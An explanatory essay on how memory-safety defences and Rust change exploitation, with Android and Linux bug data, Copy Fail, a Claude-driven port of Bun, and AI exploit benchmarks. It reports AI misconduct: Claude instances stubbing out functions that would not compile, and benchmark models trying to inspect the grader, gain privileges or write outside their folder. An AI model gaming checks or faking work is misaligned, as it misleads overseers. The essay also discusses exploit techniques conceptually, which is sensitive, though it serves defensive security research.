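Calls into C are risky because the Rust compiler can't check what the C code does with a pointer. During the Bun port, one instance of Anthropic's Claude model wrote code that passed an object to a C library to close. Rust's automatic cleanup, which normally prevents use-after-free and double-free bugs, freed the object as soon as the function had finished with it, although the library still needed it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled, but a second Claude instance caught the mistake in review.

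Reviewers and attackers can both find every unsafe block by searching for the keyword. They then have to work out whether the programmer's safety guarantee holds, which may depend on code far from the block.

### What Google counted in Android

Google's Android team has published the most detailed record of a large project adopting Rust. According to Vander Stoep, memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share had earlier fallen from 76% to 24% over six years. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

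The 2025 count covers both Google's own code and third-party open-source code in the Android platform, written in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Google published the count in November, before the year ended, but expected it to change little because Android normally fixes flaws within 90 days.

Memory-safety bugs' share of Android vulnerabilities exaggerates the improvement, because it also falls when other kinds of bug become more common. If the counts and the percentages describe the same bugs, Android had about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019, including 70 that were not memory-safety bugs. The same calculation for 2024 gives up to about 208 vulnerabilities, including around 158 of other kinds. If the number of other bugs had stayed at 70, memory-safety bugs would have made up about 42% of the 2024 total instead of 24%. The fall in the number of memory-safety bugs is therefore better evidence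 of improvement than the fall in their share.

Vander Stoep also compares bugs per million lines of code. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability:

1 / 5 = 0.2 per million lines

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 bugs per million lines. That is 5,000 times the Rust rate, though Vander Stoep more cautiously describes a reduction of more than 1,000 times. The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on one bug. If bugs turn up independently, its 95% range is about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even at the top of that range, Rust has roughly 900 times fewer known bugs per line than C and C++.

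The exact ratio is doubtful, partly because researchers have had decades to search Android's C and C++ and only a few years to search its Rust, so more of the Rust bugs may still be undiscovered. Google also chose what to write in Rust, and those parts may differ from the rest in difficulty or in how much attention attackers give them. When Vander Stoep compares how quickly developers work in each language, he matches changes by size and looks only at Google's own Android developers, but he doesn't describe similar controls for the bug rates. On the other hand, the one Rust bug never reached a public release, so counting it makes Rust look slightly worse.

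These doubts could greatly reduce the ratio without eliminating it. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If unsafe Rust were as faulty as C, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but suggests that the checks Rust still applies there help, as does developers' extra scrutiny of unsafe blocks.

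The one known bug was an overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Android's usual allocator, Scudo, had put guard pages, which fault on any access, next to the buffer, so the overflow caused a crash that an attacker could not have exploited. Google is still trying to make Scudo mandatory for phone makers. A test that gave an AI model this bug without Scudo would have overstated the danger to most Android phones.

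### Why new code matters most

Google did not rewrite all of Android. Its strategy is to write new code in safe languages and let the bugs in old code run out as people find and fix them. The simplest model of this assumes that every undiscovered bug has the same chance of being found each year. If a team stops adding memory bugs, the number left after *t* years is

B(t) = B₀ × e^(−t/L)

where B₀ is the number at the start and L is how long a bug survives on average.

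Suppose programmers working in C add 100 memory bugs to a program each year, and each bug survives four years on average. The program settles at 400 undiscovered bugs, because at that level people find 100 a year, as many as the programmers add. The team then writes all new code in Rust, and after four years the number left is

400 × e^(−4/4) ≈ 147

People now find about 37 bugs a year instead of 100, even though nobody has rewritten any old code. If half of the new code were in C, they would still find about 68 a year.

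Android's memory-safety bugs fell by more than three quarters in five years. For the finding and fixing of old bugs to explain the whole fall, bugs would have to survive 3.3 years or less on average, and Google would have had to stop adding memory-unsafe code in 2019. Google kept adding it. In Vander Stoep's figures for Google's own code, net additions of C++ far exceeded those of Rust until 2022, and Rust only moved slightly ahead in 2025. Either bugs in new code are found in less than 3.3 years on average, or other work, such as better testing, contributed a good deal to the fall.

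### What happens when AI searches old code

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported two very old bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It combined two small errors, the first normally harmless, that together let a stranger crash the machine remotely. The team ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings.

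The other was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Two parts of its decoder for the H.264 video format stored the same number in integers of different sizes, which could make the program write a few bytes out of bounds. Anthropic's researchers thought an attacker would struggle to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it, although FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Editing old C code can therefore create new bugs, so vulnerabilities in a project that does a lot of it will decline more slowly than the formula predicts.

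With an average survival of four years, a bug has about a 1 in 850 chance of lasting 27 years and a 1 in 55 chance of lasting 16. Software on this scale contains so many bugs that a few should still last that long. But Carlini and colleagues say that many of the bugs the model found were ten or twenty years old, which suggests that the formula is wrong for the hardest bugs. People find the easy ones early, and the rest can survive far longer than average. The report doesn't give the ages of all the bugs, so nobody can use it to estimate a better curve.

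AI could speed up the decay. For the example above, the table compares ordinary searching with searching by AI tools that find each bug four times as quickly.

| Years after the switch to Rust | Bugs left, ordinary search | Bugs left, search four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 312 | 147 |
| 2 | 243 | 54 |
| 4 | 147 | 7 |

At first this would look like a failure, because people would start finding bugs at a rate of 400 a year instead of 100 and would stay above the ordinary rate for nearly two years. Linux may be going through this now. Each kernel release used to fix about 500 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of flaws). *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, a news item reposted on a FreeBSD forum, attributes the recent surge to AI tools searching the kernel's code. Those CVEs aren't all memory bugs, and the figures don't yet show a peak.

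If the tools can also find bugs that nobody would otherwise have found, then old C code started with more bugs than anyone thought and was never as safe as its few reported bugs suggested. The number of bugs left in it would also have further to fall.

Faster discovery makes software safer only if the fixes keep up. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. An attacker with a similar model could find the same bugs before they were fixed. AI therefore speeds up the decay that Google relies on when developers patch quickly, but if they patch slowly or no longer maintain the software, it removes the protection that came from nobody having looked hard enough for the bugs.

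### Memory corruption in safe-language programs

Carlini and colleagues also describe a bug in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the bug was in an unsafe operation. It let a malicious virtual machine write outside its permitted area, into the monitor's own memory. Mythos Preview could easily have used the bug to crash the host, but it failed to produce a working exploit.

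Anthropic did not name the program. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a similar flaw in Firecracker, its virtual machine monitor written in Rust, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. The two may be different bugs, since Anthropic described its finding as unpatched and AWS had already listed fixed versions. AWS says running code on the host would require extra conditions, such as a modified kernel inside the virtual machine. The flaw was in a feature that is off by default, and AWS says it affected none of its services.

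It is unclear why the model failed to exploit the bug. The other defences may have stopped the model, the bug may have been too weak, or the model may have missed a method that a person would find. Carlini and colleagues thought the bug could still serve as one part of a longer exploit chain.

The Linux kernel's first CVE for Rust code, published in December 2025, was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver Android programs use to communicate with each other. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the bug to an unsafe block with a comment explaining why the operation was safe. The explanation was wrong because two threads could change the same list at once, which corrupted the list's pointers and crashed the kernel.

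Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, posted as gregkh (2025) that the bug "just causes a crash" and that attackers could not take advantage of the corruption. Rudra, in *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*, took the same view. But OSV rates the bug 7.8 out of 10, or high severity, with the top rating for damage to secrecy and integrity as well as for crashes. Kroah-Hartman's post doesn't explain why attackers couldn't use the corrupted pointers, and the OSV score may reflect caution about any memory corruption in a kernel, so neither source settles whether attackers could exploit the bug.

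Kroah-Hartman added that the kernel team had issued 159 CVEs for C code on the same day. That comparison is weak evidence of which language is safer, because the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

Two later flaws in the same driver could do more harm. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43433*, the driver read values back from memory on the assumption that another program couldn't change them, which in the worst case could let an attacker gain privileges. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434*, the other flaw let a local attacker write to Binder memory that is normally read-only, and combined with another vulnerability it could also let the attacker gain privileges. Ownership rules don't prevent the first mistake, which concerns whom the driver should trust.

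Kroah-Hartman estimates that Rust would eliminate about 80% of the kernel's CVEs and leave mostly logic bugs, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*. This is higher than the 61% of kernel flaws that Li and colleagues credited to CHERI with revocation, but it is an experienced maintainer's judgement rather than a count. It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026) connects the figure to an unfinished Rust feature for handling untrusted data.

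### How quickly can existing software change?

Some projects are moving to Rust quickly. Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Google is also working with Arm and the software company Collabora on a Rust driver for Mali graphics processors. It would be a useful test, because bugs in the existing driver let attackers get around memory tagging. Rust could help track which pages the graphics processor still uses, but the code that sets up its page tables would probably have to be unsafe Rust. According to Slashdot, some parts of the Linux kernel will soon accept new drivers only in Rust, and the C version of Binder will be removed.

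Developers also have less reason to resist Rust than they once did. Vander Stoep reports that Google's reviewers spend about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and that developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes.

Rewriting old code has been the slow part of moving to memory-safe languages, and governments have pushed for more rewriting and better tools. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged software makers to publish plans by January 2026 for dealing with memory-safety bugs in existing products. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) pays researchers to automate the translation.

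Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to port Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once, some translating files, others reviewing the results, and others applying corrections. The port passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at the model's public price, and estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers a year.

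Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, and his account is the main source for all of this. One outside check supports part of it. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it contained the new, unreleased version of Bun, as Sumner had said. That shows the port was in use, but does not show how secure it is.

The method depended on unusually good tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged against the new code and made more than a million checks. A project whose tests call its internal C functions would have to translate those tests too. The tests didn't catch every bug. Sumner lists 19 regressions, all since fixed. Partway through the port, the Claude instances also started putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

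About 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%, are inside unsafe blocks. Sumner rounds this to 4%, the same share that Google reports for Android. The matching figures don't mean the two codebases are equally safe, because Google's developers wrote Rust from the start, while the port follows the structure of the Zig code and so keeps some of its ways of using pointers. Sumner expects the share to fall as his team rewrites the code in more idiomatic Rust. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% are a single line, often a call into a C library or a pointer that came from C++.

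The port also left a large amount of C and C++ in place. About a fifth of Bun's own code was C++, and Bun still relies on JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine. An attacker using a malicious script could therefore look for the same kinds of engine bugs as before.

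## Which exploit skills lose value and which gain?

Many systems will resemble Bun for years, with some parts in Rust and others still in C or C++. An attacker's skills will therefore be more useful in some parts of a system than in others. A skill loses value when a defence removes the step that requires it or makes that step unreliable, and gains value when a larger share of the attacks that still work depend on it.

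The table shows how this applies to each step of an exploit when each defence is fully on, meaning synchronous tagging, CHERI with revocation, and programs written mostly in safe code with a few unsafe blocks.

| Step | Memory tagging | PAC | CHERI | Memory-safe languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a memory bug | More important. Fewer bugs are usable, so attackers need more of them. | Unchanged. The bugs are still in the code. | More important, for the same reason as under tagging. | Costlier. Only unsafe blocks and remaining C are likely to contain one. |
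| Judge whether the bug is usable | More important. Attackers want the few bugs that never cause a mismatch. | More important. A bug that only overwrites a code pointer now causes a crash. | More important. Attackers must work out which genuine pointers the bug exposes. | More important. Attackers must check whether a programmer's safety guarantee holds. |
| Arrange memory | Costlier. Reused memory usually has a new tag. | Unchanged. Signatures don't affect where objects go. | Mostly removed. Revocation disables old pointers before memory is reused. | Removed in safe code. |
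| Leak an address or other secret | More important. A leaked pointer includes its tag. | More important. A copied signature may pass the check. | Removed for addresses, which give no access by themselves. | Removed in safe code, except through logic bugs. |
| Build a primitive | Costlier. Each new target needs a matching tag. | Unchanged. Most data pointers are unsigned. | Costlier. It reaches only what existing pointers reach. | Removed in safe code. |
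| Divert the flow of execution | Unchanged. Tag checks don't cover where a program jumps. | Costlier. It takes a bypass or a reusable signed pointer. | Costlier. Attackers can only swap one valid code pointer for another. | Removed in safe code. |
| Change data instead | More important. Tags don't protect fields within one allocation from each other. | More important. Plain data has no signature. | More important. Plain data within bounds is still writable. | Costlier. It takes an error in unsafe code. |
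| Escape a sandbox | Costlier where the code outside is tagged. | Costlier. Attackers may need a bypass to call system functions. | More important. Compartments add boundaries inside programs. | Costlier where the code outside is in a safe language. |
| Find and use a logic bug | More important. There is no bad access to catch. | Unchanged. Memory bugs still give read and write access. | More important. The kernel's pointers are all valid. | More important. Logic bugs are most of what is left. |

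Judging whether a bug is usable is the only step that gains value under all four defences. When most memory bugs led to the same read and write access, an attacker could work with almost any of them. Under tagging or CHERI, an attacker who picks the wrong bug may work on it for days without getting a working exploit.

The cell on code pointers under CHERI depends on sealing, which locks a capability so that a program can use it only in a fixed way. Li and colleagues explain that CHERI seals function pointers and return addresses, so code can enter a function only at its start. An attacker can still replace one sealed pointer with another valid one.

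Li and colleagues also compared CHERI with Rust on the 234 Linux driver flaws. They estimate that Rust would have stopped 84%, against 70% for CHERI with revocation. Much of the difference comes from mistakes about how long an object lives, where Rust stops 50 of 51 flaws and CHERI stops 30. The flaws that CHERI misses include double frees and memory leaks. The two are closer on race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of parallel work. Rust stops 40 of the 43 races, and CHERI stops 36 with revocation but only three without it.

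### Why changing data survives

Chen and colleagues built their data-only attacks by hand in 2005 and had to know what each variable in a server meant. Ten years later, Hu, Chua and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Generation of Data-Oriented Exploits*, using a technique called data-flow stitching. Their tool traces how values move through a program and looks for ways to join routes that the programmer kept apart. On the chat server, one route might carry an encryption key from a file into memory, while another carries a display name from memory to the network. A memory error that joins the two routes sends out the key, although every jump the server makes is legitimate.

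In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues searched nine programs for short runs of instructions that the program already executes and that can copy, add or store values in memory the attacker controls. They also searched for loops that let the attacker choose which run to use next. They found 7,518 usable runs and 5,052 such loops. An attacker still needs a memory error that can reach them, so the counts show how many runs and loops are available to use, not how many programs an attacker could take over.

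Kernel attackers rarely need anything so elaborate. The identity of each program's user, the permissions on each open file and the tables that map memory are all stored as ordinary data in the kernel, and changing one field can be enough. Most of the iPhone exploits that Azad reviewed worked towards an access right of this sort. *Beyond Control* (2024) looks for new targets among the objects that Linux's file systems use. *CHERI under Fault Injection* lists bypassing other mitigations among the possible results of a data-only attack, so attackers can also target the defences themselves.

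PAC doesn't sign plain data such as the administrator number, and tagging doesn't check whether a new value is right. Tagging still makes data-only attacks harder because it can block the bad write they usually need first, but it doesn't stop overflows within one record. It should therefore reduce the number of data-only attacks, though they will probably make up a larger share of the attacks that still work. An exploit test that counts only code execution as success would miss data-only attacks.

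### Copy Fail under each defence

On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel's encryption code. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* traces it to a 2017 change that made the code process data in place, without first copying it to a separate buffer. The kernel's page cache holds copies of recently used files in memory, and programs across the machine read those copies. The flaw let an ordinary user change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of a file they could read but not write.

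CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker alter the cached copy of a program that runs with administrator rights, and so take control of the machine. The file on disk never changes, so tools that check files for tampering don't detect the attack.

Many kernel exploits have to win a race or know memory locations specific to a particular kernel build. Copy Fail requires neither, and Theori's demonstration ran unmodified on four Linux distributions. The flaw itself provides a reliable write, so the attacker doesn't have to arrange memory, leak an address or build a primitive. The attacker only has to choose which data to change, which makes Copy Fail a logic bug exploited through a data-only attack.

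Theori's AI tool scanned the kernel's encryption code in about an hour, according to Xint Code's disclosure page, *Copy Fail*. That hour probably excludes some human work, since CERT Coordination Center credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, with the tool's assistance.

Memory tagging would almost certainly not have stopped Copy Fail. The write lands outside the intended output area, but the kernel gets there through its own list of pages, not by running a pointer past the end of an allocation. It builds the pointer to the cached page in the usual way, so the pointer's tag either matches the memory's or is the one value that Linux doesn't check.

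PAC would not have stopped it either. The attacker doesn't alter a code pointer, and the kernel runs only instructions that its developers wrote.

CHERI would probably have failed too, though kernel developers could use it to prevent flaws of this kind. If Linux on CHERI reached cached files through a shortcut like CheriBSD's, a four-byte write inside the right page would be within bounds, even in the version whose bounds cover only one page. But the processor would have blocked the write if the kernel had given the encryption code read-only capabilities for file pages. To do that, the developers would have had to recognise that the page belonged to a file and must not change, which they overlooked in 2017.

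Whether Rust would have prevented the flaw depends on how programmers had described the cached pages to the compiler. If the kernel had lent out cached pages through read-only references, an encryption routine that wrote to them would not have compiled. A line-by-line translation that used raw pointers in unsafe blocks would have kept the flaw. Rust is little help when the programmer forgets a permission check. Li and colleagues trace seven driver flaws to security and permission mistakes, and neither Rust nor CHERI stops any of them.

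A separate kernel limits the damage. The CERT Coordination Center notes that an attacker inside a virtual machine can't use Copy Fail directly to reach the host or its other customers. Containers don't give that protection, because they isolate programs but share one kernel. In *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, Schneier (2026) points out that software build jobs and AI agents with shell access often run in such shared environments, so a flaw that requires a local account can affect many people.

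Like Copy Fail, the 2022 flaw Dirty Pipe let ordinary users write to the cached copies of read-only files. On 7 May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two similar flaws in the kernel's networking code. Kim says a failed attempt doesn't crash the kernel. InfoQ suggests that reviewers missed these flaws because they look mainly for cryptographic correctness in such code and seldom check where the memory came from.

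*Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) describes two later flaws, Fragnesia and PinTheft, and PinTheft is not purely a logic bug. The kernel loses track of who owns a page and keeps a pointer to it after freeing it, much as in the Mali driver flaws that got around tagging. Tagging might therefore miss PinTheft too, while CHERI might stop it if kernel revocation existed and covered such pages.

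Rice also found more than 300 public code repositories claiming to have new versions of the Copy Fail exploit. Over 85% of those his team reviewed were copies or had only cosmetic changes. Because one exploit works on so many systems, skill at adapting an exploit to each version of its target is worth much less here.

### Are attackers moving to logic bugs?

Google's yearly reviews of zero-days seem at first to support this. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and classed roughly 35% of them, or about 32, as memory corruption. The rest include missing access checks, design flaws and command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. For 2024, Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google* lists use-after-free and command injection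 as the most common types, with eight cases each out of 75.

A falling share of memory bugs doesn't show that attackers are using more logic bugs. If attackers use 60 memory bugs and 40 other flaws in one year, then 30 memory bugs and 40 other flaws in the next, the share of other flaws rises from 40% to 57% even though their number hasn't changed. Charrier and colleagues give their 35% without a matching figure for earlier years, so it can't show a trend. Android's own bug counts show the fall in memory bugs more clearly, but they cover reported flaws, most of which attackers may never have used.

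The mix of products explains much of the 2025 figure. Enterprise products accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, up from 36 of 78 in 2024, and about half of the 43 were in security and networking products. Charrier and colleagues found that these products often failed to validate input or check whether users were authorized.

In one case, attackers chained three flaws in a SonicWall remote-access appliance, none of which involved memory corruption. Two of the three were in components that run on Java and Python, so switching to a memory-safe language would not have removed them. Memory tagging probably did not push attackers towards these appliances, since in 2025 it mainly protected a small number of phones.

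Phones and browsers are a better test because their makers have added the most defences. Attackers there mostly kept using memory bugs. Charrier and colleagues report that use-after-free remained a leading way into browsers and operating-system kernels. Of the five browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that they describe, four relied on memory errors. All five went through the operating system or graphics software, not through a general flaw in the browser's sandbox. One used a use-after-free bug in the system that runs Java code on Android, which shows that a program in a safe language can still depend on unsafe code underneath.

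Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 zero-days, while operating-system zero-days rose from 31 to 39. Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working, but say attackers may also have become better at hiding. Several phone attacks used three or more flaws each, so their count of flaws makes phone exploitation look more common than a count of attacks would. Google probably also misses some attacks on routers and firewalls, which usually lack intrusion-detection software.

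The iPhone exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword fit the same pattern, since both paired PAC bypasses with memory bugs. But Coruna's exploits are older than Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), so they don't show how attackers will respond to it.

Penligent's *Copy Fail CVE-2026-31431 Four Bytes to Root* reports that CISA has added Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so attackers do use kernel logic bugs when they are this reliable. But we can't tell from an entry whether the attacker would otherwise have used a memory bug. CISA also adds old flaws when it learns that attackers have used them, so the number of entries per year is a poor guide to when attackers changed their methods.

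### Why attackers may stay with memory bugs

Apple describes memory-safety vulnerabilities as "interchangeable, powerful". On an unprotected system, a bug in an image decoder and a bug in a network service can give an attacker the same kind of read and write access, so the attacker can reuse the rest of the exploit. A logic bug often gives only what one feature allows. On the chat server, the password-reset flaw gives an attacker other people's accounts but not control of the server. An attacker who has already built exploits around memory access may therefore prefer to bypass memory protections rather than switch to logic bugs.

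Attackers can also pick a target that lacks the defence. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images aimed at an image-decoding library on Samsung phones. The library was written in C++, built without PAC, and ran inside a system service with no sandbox of its own. One memory bug was enough to run code in that service, which already had access to the phone's stored photos and videos, so the attackers didn't need to take over the kernel. Google hasn't confirmed that anyone used this bug before Samsung fixed it, but says that two zero-days from 2025 could be exploited under the same conditions.

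Similarly, Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* credits MiraclePtr, a change to how Chrome handles pointers, with preventing the exploitation of use-after-free bugs, and reports that attackers were turning to third-party components and libraries. This software is less protected and may still contain plenty of memory bugs.

Two developments may weaken the case for staying with memory bugs. Memory bugs were attractive because they were interchangeable, but they may be losing that advantage under MIE, since Apple's own attackers failed to rebuild old exploit chains. Copy Fail also suggests that logic bugs can be interchangeable. Within weeks, researchers found several related flaws in different parts of the kernel that lead to the same write to cached files. So far, this evidence comes from one family of flaws in one kernel.

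Attackers will most likely turn first to unprotected C and C++, then pay for bypasses where the target is valuable enough, and rely more on logic bugs as both become harder. Clear evidence of a switch would be phone exploit chains that contain fewer memory bugs each year while the number of successful attacks holds steady. Google's published figures don't show that yet.

### Which steps will matter most?

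The ranking below is a judgement about attacks a few years from now on systems with these defences switched on. A step has more weight if an attacker's skill at it better predicts their chance of success.

| Rank | Step | Weight compared with today | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge whether a bug is usable | Higher | High | A reliable, reusable bypass would make most memory bugs usable again. |
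| 2 | Find and use a logic bug | Higher | Medium | Attackers on phones still mostly use memory bugs. |
| 3 | Choose which data to change | Higher | Medium | Browser attackers still needed to call system functions. |
| 4 | Build a primitive | Similar, but harder to do | Medium | Rust could remove this step from much new code. |
| 5 | Escape a sandbox or compartment | Higher | Medium | One bug in a privileged service can make an escape unnecessary. |
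| 6 | Find a memory bug | Similar | Low | AI tools may make these bugs cheap to find, or help developers fix most of them. |
| 7 | Leak an address or other secret | Depends on the hardware | Low | Tagging raises its value and CHERI lowers it. |
| 8 | Arrange memory | Lower | Medium | Attackers still need it for many bugs in unprotected C. |
| 9 | Divert the flow of execution | Lower | Medium | The iPhone kits show that some attackers will pay to keep doing it. |

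Logic bugs rank below judgement partly because they require judgement too. An attacker who finds odd behaviour in a kernel has to work out whether it breaks a security rule, without a crash as a clue. Logic bugs could still move to first place if flaws like Copy Fail prove common in other large programs.

How the skill of leaking secrets ranks depends on what chip makers decide. It could rise to fourth if most phones and servers come with memory tagging and researchers keep finding ways to learn tags without causing a crash. It could fall to last if a large chip maker adopts CHERI.

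## How far do AI systems get when the defences are on?

Two large benchmarks published in May 2026 measure how well AI models turn known bugs into exploits, but neither includes memory tagging, PAC or CHERI. Evidence about those defences comes from a few attempts on Apple's newest systems, and the best documented of these began in April 2026.

### Forty-one bugs in V8

Each of the 41 tasks in *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley's V8 test, gives a model a vulnerable copy of the engine, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. The model can rebuild and debug the engine and submit any number of attempts for grading within 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on hours or dollars would penalise models whose providers are slow or expensive.

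The V8 sandbox, randomised addresses and stack canaries were on, as they are in Chrome. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who exploits one of these bugs in a deployed version of V8, so the tasks resemble paid professional work.

Lee and Brumley ran each of nine models three times on each bug and counted a step as reached if any of the three runs reached it. Their 16 steps fall into five tiers. The table covers four of the models and shows on how many of the 41 bugs each one reached each tier in the main runs. The top tier is split into its two steps.

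| What the model achieved | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Built a primitive inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Leaked, read or wrote memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the flow of execution | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
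| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We learn little from the first row, because the model has the patch and only needs to read it. Many patches also include a test that triggers the bug, which makes the task in the second row easier too.

Most of the public models stopped at the V8 sandbox. Five public models built a primitive inside the sandbox in 54 model-bug pairings and escaped it in two, both with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models rarely ran out of turns at this point, so Lee and Brumley think the obstacle was reasoning and that a larger budget would not have helped much.

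Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did much better. Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary on the ladder, but they base this on the 21 bugs with which it did leave the sandbox. It had built a primitive inside the sandbox for 35 bugs, so it failed to get out with 14 of them, or two in five. Its overall result is the product of two rates:

35/41 × 18/35 ≈ 0.85 × 0.51 ≈ 0.44

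The strongest model therefore lost about half of its exploits to a defence that acts after the attacker has gained a primitive. Some of those losses may be due to the bugs themselves rather than the sandbox, since Lee and Brumley did not run the same tasks with the sandbox off.

The public models did best on type confusion bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, because the relevant code is small and a model can follow it from end to end. None of them built a primitive from a bug in the just-in-time compiler, where a model must reason about several stages of optimisation and about when V8 compiles a function. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds of bug.

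Three runs on each of 41 bugs, at an average of $204 a run, cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug that Mythos Preview exploited. On the bugs it exploited, it usually finished between turns 110 and 200.

Lee and Brumley also ran a coached version, in which automatic messages told a model to submit what it had, to consolidate when its turns were running low, or to continue if it stopped early. Coaching helped some models and harmed others. With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox with 27 bugs instead of 21 but ran its own code with 16 instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues report a higher figure for the model, code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs, because they combine both sets of runs and so count six attempts at each bug instead of three.

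Using OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one bug at a cost of $17.80. Only one other model on the public scoreboard has achieved code execution. Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, report that it did so on two bugs, also using its developer's own tool.

These figures probably overstate the share of V8 bugs that a model could exploit, because the 41 bugs come from a public tracker of V8 exploits and are likely to be easier to exploit than a typical V8 flaw. The tests also ran V8 on its own, without the separate sandbox that Chrome puts around each tab. Cheng and colleagues compare the top step to taking control of one tab, and an attacker would still have to escape that tab's sandbox.

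For one bug, CVE-2023-6702, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

### How the grading resists cheating

A model can fake success in a test like this by printing the expected output, reusing an address from an earlier run or reading the answer from a file. Lee and Brumley designed their grader to give these shortcuts no credit, and it doesn't use another AI model to judge the result.

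To check that an input triggers the bug, the grader runs it on both the vulnerable and the repaired engine and compares the results. To check that an exploit can read memory, the grader places a new random number there and checks that the exploit can retrieve it. It checks writing in the same way. To check that an exploit can control the program, the grader picks a random location each round, and the exploit has to send execution there.

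In the final step, the exploit must give V8's main thread a random name. JavaScript has no function for this, so a renamed thread is good evidence that the model ran its own code.

The grader repeats this for three rounds, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three succeed. It collects the results through a private channel, so printed text doesn't count, and it turns off the functions that a script could use to read files.

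An audit of 615 of the main runs found 429 submissions containing a fixed address that a model had leaked or guessed earlier. All of them failed when the layout changed. In 19 other cases a model tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the test machine, and in two it tried to write outside its own folder. None of these attempts earned credit.

Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the bugs are public and people have written about many of them. A copied exploit that relies on fixed addresses would fail, but a model could still remember the general method. Lee and Brumley saw models draw on known techniques, much as human specialists do, and don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

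The accounts also disagree about who ran the Claude models. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but wasn't involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that their company ran all the Claude models and that the benchmark's creators then verified the results and transcripts. The disagreement matters less because grading was automatic. But Lee and Brumley have published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders can't read the Mythos Preview runs that produced the most striking result.

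### ExploitGym and Firefox

*ExploitGym* is much larger, with 898 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of open-source programs. The model receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code on a target machine and retrieve a secret value from it. A second AI model judges whether the first used the intended bug.

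In the baseline runs, with mitigations off, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended bug on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, on 15. Counting successes through other bugs, the totals were 226 and 36. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview improved on all three kinds of target and was one of only two models that could often exploit the kernel.

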